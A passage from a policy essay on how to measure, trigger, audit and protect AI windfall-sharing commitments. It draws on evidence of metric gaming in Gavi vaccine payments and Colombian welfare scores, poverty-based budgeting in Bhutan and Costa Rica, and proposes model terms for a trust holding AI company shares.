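| Choose recipients | Income | From tax records | No, but recipients can hide it | After a year | Poorly |
| | Deprivation score | By repeating interviews | No, but local officials can | Every few years | Yes, with updated minimums |
| Prevent reversal | Governance share | From legal documents | Through secret agreements | At once | Yes, while courts work |
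| Check results | Consumption access | By surveys | With difficulty | Within two years | Yes |
| | Capabilities | By surveys and tests | By coaching people for the tests | Within a few years | Yes |
| | Reported wellbeing | By repeating surveys | By influencing answers | Within months | Uncertain over decades |
| | Use of AI | Rarely, as companies hold the data | Easily | Daily | Barely |

No measure for starting payments passes every test. A company can keep its profit low, which is the main weakness of the Windfall Clause's trigger, and its market value can rise sharply on expectations that are never met. Using two triggers helps, but how they are combined matters. Suppose each trigger misses a real windfall 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If either one can start payments, the pair misses only 4% of windfalls but gives false alarms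 19% of the time. If both are required, false alarms drop to 1%, but the pair misses 36% of windfalls. Letting either one start payments is better when the first payments are small, because a false alarm then costs little and a miss could leave people with no income.

Payments fixed in dollars lose value when prices rise, so a promise of $1,000 a year is worth much less if rents triple. A promise of 2% of a company's shares gains value as the company grows, but may be worthless if the company fails. A commitment could guarantee enough to cover basic needs and pay a share of the gains on top.

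### Goodhart's law

Any measure used to allocate money is likely to become less accurate. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but some of the clearest evidence comes from foreign aid.

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. UW News' *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) describes how University of Washington researchers compared those reports with household surveys. Governments reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys showed only 7.4 million. Gavi paid $290 million when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. In 16 of the 51 countries, governments reported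 more than twice the increase that the surveys showed.

The payments probably didn't cause all of the exaggeration. Worldwide, official vaccination rates were 12 percentage points above the survey estimates when Gavi began in 1999, and the gap had grown to 16 points by 2006. Clinics can lose records or count a child twice even when no payment depends on the count. But the researchers found that the gaps in the funded countries started to widen when Gavi's money arrived. Gavi suspended the payments while experts reviewed the evidence, and pointed out that the study had found no misuse of funds.

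Some evidence also favours the scheme. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries that Gavi had audited twice between 2002 and 2005. The quality of reporting improved, and vaccination coverage rose in eight of the nine. This is consistent with the larger study, since countries can vaccinate more children and still exaggerate how many. The two audits may also have given these countries more reason than others to keep good records.

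Sometimes the government itself is deceived. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found that official school enrolment figures in Africa diverged from survey estimates after governments replaced school fees with per-pupil grants. The Center for Global Development explains that in Kenya, schools that reported more pupils got more teachers and money, while parents answering a survey had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

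Audits help only if the penalty is large enough. A government earned $20 from Gavi for each extra child it falsely reported. If auditors caught one false report in ten, the government would keep $20 nine times for every fine it paid, so cheating would be profitable unless the fine exceeded $180. An AI company might save billions of dollars by understating its profit, so the fine would have to be enormous. The company would also have a reason to exaggerate how much good its payments did.

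Sharp cut-offs make cheating more attractive. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores bunched at 47 after local officials learned the formula. Separate household surveys, which didn't affect anybody's benefits, showed no bunching. Reducing a benefit gradually as the score rises would mean families gain less from lowering their score by a point, though more families would have a small reason to hide what they own.

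Keeping the formula secret might prevent this, but people could not then check whether officials had treated them fairly. Camacho and Conover found less bunching in towns with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, although these towns may have differed in other ways. A better defence than secrecy is to check results with different measures from the ones that determine payments. Gavi's experts concluded that no single source of data was a "gold standard", and advised Gavi to keep using estimates that the World Health Organization and UNICEF compile from several sources.

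### Dividing money by poverty scores

Governments can also use poverty scores to divide money among districts. A district's average score is harder to manipulate than a family's score, because a local official would have to change many answers to move it. Bhutan is the best-documented example. OPHI's *Handbook 2024* (2025), from the Oxford centre that helps produce the global MPI, gives Bhutan's formula for district grants in the five-year plan that began in 2013. The national poverty index had a weight of 45%, population 35%, and area and transport costs 10% each.

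Suppose each factor enters as the district's share of the national total, and a district has 40% of the country's poverty, 20% of its people, 10% of its area and 20% of its transport costs. Its share of the money is

0.45 × 40% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.10 × 20% = 28%.

If the district then halved its share of the country's poverty, it would get only 19%, so its success would cut its grant by about a third. Updating the scores only every few years reduces this problem, because a district can keep its grant for a while after it improves.

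Poverty fell in countries that used such scores, but that doesn't show the scores were the reason. In Bhutan, the poverty rate on the national index fell from 12.7% in 2012 to 5.8% in 2017. In Costa Rica, it fell from 21.7% to 18.8% between 2014 and 2018, according to Conconi, Hernández-Licona and Pinilla-Roncancio (2025), in *Budget Allocation using National Multidimensional Poverty Indices*. They attribute much of the decline to budgeting by the index. But Costa Rica began budgeting this way only with the 2017 programmes, and neither country has been compared with similar places that kept the old method.

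Money can also go to the right district and still not reach people. Costa Ricans had to apply to the programmes, so a larger budget achieved little until caseworkers visited poor households and told them what they could claim.

A poverty score doesn't show why people are poor. In Santos Reyes Yucuná, a Mexican municipality where 99.9% of people were poor in 2015, the index showed that many residents lacked drainage, food and water. Researchers who went there found that water shortages were the main cause. The shortages damaged farming and pushed families to migrate, which interrupted their children's schooling. A government that looked only at low school attendance might have built another classroom instead of addressing the water shortages. OPHI reports that extreme poverty there fell from 97.5% to 41.4% by 2020.

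Mexico's experience also shows the risk of letting a payer abolish its auditor, since the payer could then escape unfavourable findings without falsifying any figures. Mexico's independent evaluator, Coneval, rated nearly 250 social programmes, and from 2015 the government used the ratings to decide which ones to fund. According to Mexico News Daily, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador criticised the agency when it contradicted his account of his record, and he later drafted the reform that ended its independence. LatinNews' *In brief* (2025) reported that the national statistics institute took over Coneval's work in July 2025 and promised to be independent and objective, a promise it may keep.

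### Cash, shares, services or votes

People who agree on the data may still disagree about what a commitment should provide. Suppose a fund has $1 billion for a region of a million people, 200,000 of whom can't reach a clinic.

People who favour cash would pay everyone $1,000, because a tenant knows better than an official whether she needs medicine or a month's rent, and because cash is cheap to deliver. They would judge the result by what people could consume after paying for housing. They might also use equivalent income, which adjusts income for health and work according to how much each person values them.

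An advocate of wider ownership would instead give everyone $1,000 of shares. At a 5% return, the shares pay $50 a year, so recipients need 20 years to receive as much as the cash plan pays at once. But they still own the shares after that, and their payments grow if AI profits do. For advocates of this plan, ownership shares are the most important measure. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the Alaskan and Norwegian funds. That is a good reason to buy shares in many industries, but not to leave people without assets.

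The money could instead guarantee a minimum of health care, at $5,000 for each person who can't reach a clinic. A resident can't build a clinic with $1,000, and if the region has too few doctors, giving everyone cash might only raise their fees. An Alkire-Foster index would show whether fewer people fell below the minimum. The other 800,000 residents would get nothing, which supporters of cash payments would consider unfair to those who are poor but live near a clinic.

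A fourth group would first ask who gets to decide, so it would measure governance shares. Residents who can dismiss the fund's managers can correct a bad choice and don't have to hope that a generous payment will last. But a vote could go badly for the 200,000, because the majority already have clinics and might choose cash.

The four groups would disagree most about someone who is healthy and has plenty of money but no say over the fund. Supporters of cash would see little wrong with her situation, while those who want people to have a say would think the commitment had failed her.

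Whether a commitment provides cash, shares or services, neither the number of AI users nor the dollars a company gives away should count as proof that people benefit. In all three cases, evaluators need to know about housing costs, since higher rents could absorb the cash or dividends, or force a family to move away from its clinic. All three also need protection against a payer who changes its mind. A commitment could therefore specify how to check results and prevent reversal before anyone decides which of the three to provide.

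### Three futures

The right measures also depend on what kind of economy AI produces. The table gives judgements for three possibilities.

| Measure | Wages still matter | Full automation, few owners | Cheap goods, scarce land and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Good guide for most people | Shows payments, but not whether they will last | Overstates gains if rents rise |
| Reported wellbeing | Useful, especially after job loss | May be high among people with no security | May stay flat as people compare themselves |
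| Consumption access | Good guide | Good guide to the present only | Good if it shows housing separately |
| Access to AI | Helps show who can compete for work | Says little about who gets the profits | Overstates gains |
| Ownership share | Weak guide for most people | Best guide to future income | Good only if it includes land |
| Governance share | Useful, though workers can also strike | Essential | Should cover decisions about land use |
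| Capabilities | Good guide, but slow | Good guide | Good if minimums rise with living standards |

If wages still matter, national averages can hide the people who need help. If 2% of workers lose 60% of their pay and everyone else's stays the same, total pay falls by only 1.2%. The labour share might hardly change, so a trigger based on it would not help those workers. Wage insurance based on each worker's own loss would work better.

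If a few people owned a fully automated economy, everyone else's income and consumption could look healthy until the owners stopped paying them. The most important measure might be how many months of payments a trust could make from money the owners can't access.

If goods become very cheap but land stays scarce, households with more cash may bid up the rent on the same homes, and much of the money then goes to landlords. A commitment based only on AI companies' profits would also leave out landowners' gains. A public fund that owned land as well as shares could recover some of those gains. Status is harder to share because it is relative, so payments cannot raise it for everyone.

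### People outside the countries that own the AI

American proposals would mostly benefit Americans. Chen (2026) reported in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* that US officials had considered taking stakes in AI companies to share the gains with the American public. Taxing the companies would have a similar limit because, as O’Keefe and colleagues note, taxes mainly benefit citizens of the state that collects them. A company's own fund, by contrast, can pay people anywhere.

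Even a large fund would have to choose whom to pay. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth about $74 billion in late November, so a 5% payout would be $3.7 billion a year. That is about 45 cents for each person in the world, or just over $5 for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty, according to Dennis and colleagues. The same money could pay $300 a year to about 12 million people. A deprivation score could help choose which districts receive payments, and everyone in those districts could be eligible, so nobody would gain by misreporting their circumstances.

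A trigger based on American jobs would also miss harm to people abroad. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to robots in Texas while America's labour share stayed the same. People in extreme poverty already need help, so helping them doesn't require a trigger. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting now with low-risk options such as basic digital infrastructure, and including poorer countries in decisions about AI.

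Recipients abroad can't vote out a government that breaks its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between countries much the same, from power-sharing, which changes it. Money or access that the United States could cut off would usually be benefit-sharing, while real influence over how it develops AI would be power-sharing. The essay suggests making promises more credible with outside inspectors, small steps that either side can reverse, and valuable assets in escrow, which a third party would hand over if someone broke the agreement. But it warns that a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break any agreement without serious consequences. That is a strong reason to transfer assets early and hold them in more than one country.

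### A model set of terms

The terms below would suit an AI company that gives shares to an independent trust. Evidence from vaccination payments and Colombia's scores supports using independent surveys and avoiding sharp cut-offs. All the numbers are judgements and could reasonably be different.

| Job | Measure and term | Who audits it | When to review the measure | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
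| Start contributions | Company's average market value over 12 months passes 1% of world output | Accountants whom the trust hires | Every five years | The 1% threshold |
| Start payments at home | Labour share falls five points below its ten-year average, or the share of households unable to afford basic needs rises by a quarter | National statisticians, with outside economists repeating the calculation | Every three years | Acting on either signal |
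| Set the size | Company gives 2% of its shares at the threshold, and 2% more each time its value doubles relative to world output. Trust pays out 4% of its average value over three years | The same accountants | Every five years | How much a company owes |
| Choose recipients | Half for equal payments at home, half for the poorest districts abroad by deprivation score | Survey teams from outside those districts | Every five years, with new surveys | The equal split, and what counts as deprivation |
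| Prevent reversal | Two years of payments in reserve, and recipients' representatives must agree to any cut | Lawyers and accountants whom the representatives choose | Every year | How much security to buy |
| Check results | Consumption after housing, capabilities and life satisfaction | Researchers whom neither the company nor the trust's managers can dismiss | Every five years | How to weigh conflicting results |

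Contributions would start before payments at home, so the trust could build up assets while wages still supported most people. Payments abroad would start as soon as the trust had shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so it would probably pass the 1% threshold if its share price held for a year. If its value then rose to 8% of world output, it would have given the trust 8% of its shares. The terms would have to cover subsidiaries and successor companies, or the company could avoid contributing by moving its AI business to one of them. The trust could sell shares to make payments, since AI companies may pay no dividends.

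Averaging the trust's value over three years would protect recipients from a crash. If the trust was worth $100 billion for two years and then $40 billion, the 4% payout would be $3.2 billion instead of $1.6 billion. But that would be 8% of the trust's remaining value, so it couldn't keep paying that much for long if prices stayed low.

The reserve and the representatives' veto are there because one governor halved Alaska's dividend. Anthropic's fund is much more flexible. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, and that three days after the announcement it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. That flexibility is useful if needs change, but recipients can't plan around money that the company may redirect.

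To check results, the trust could choose by lottery which eligible districts to pay first. Researchers would then compare them with districts still waiting, which would separate the effect of the payments from that of general growth. The figures from Bhutan and Costa Rica can't separate the two. The survey answers should have no effect on what any district receives, so that nobody has a reason to change them.

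A company could use a review to replace a measure that had become expensive. Any change should therefore need the consent of the recipients' representatives, take effect only two years later, and not affect payments already due. The trust should publish the old and new measures side by side during those two years. It should also hold an early review if the measures diverge sharply, for example if average income rises by 10% while consumption after housing falls.
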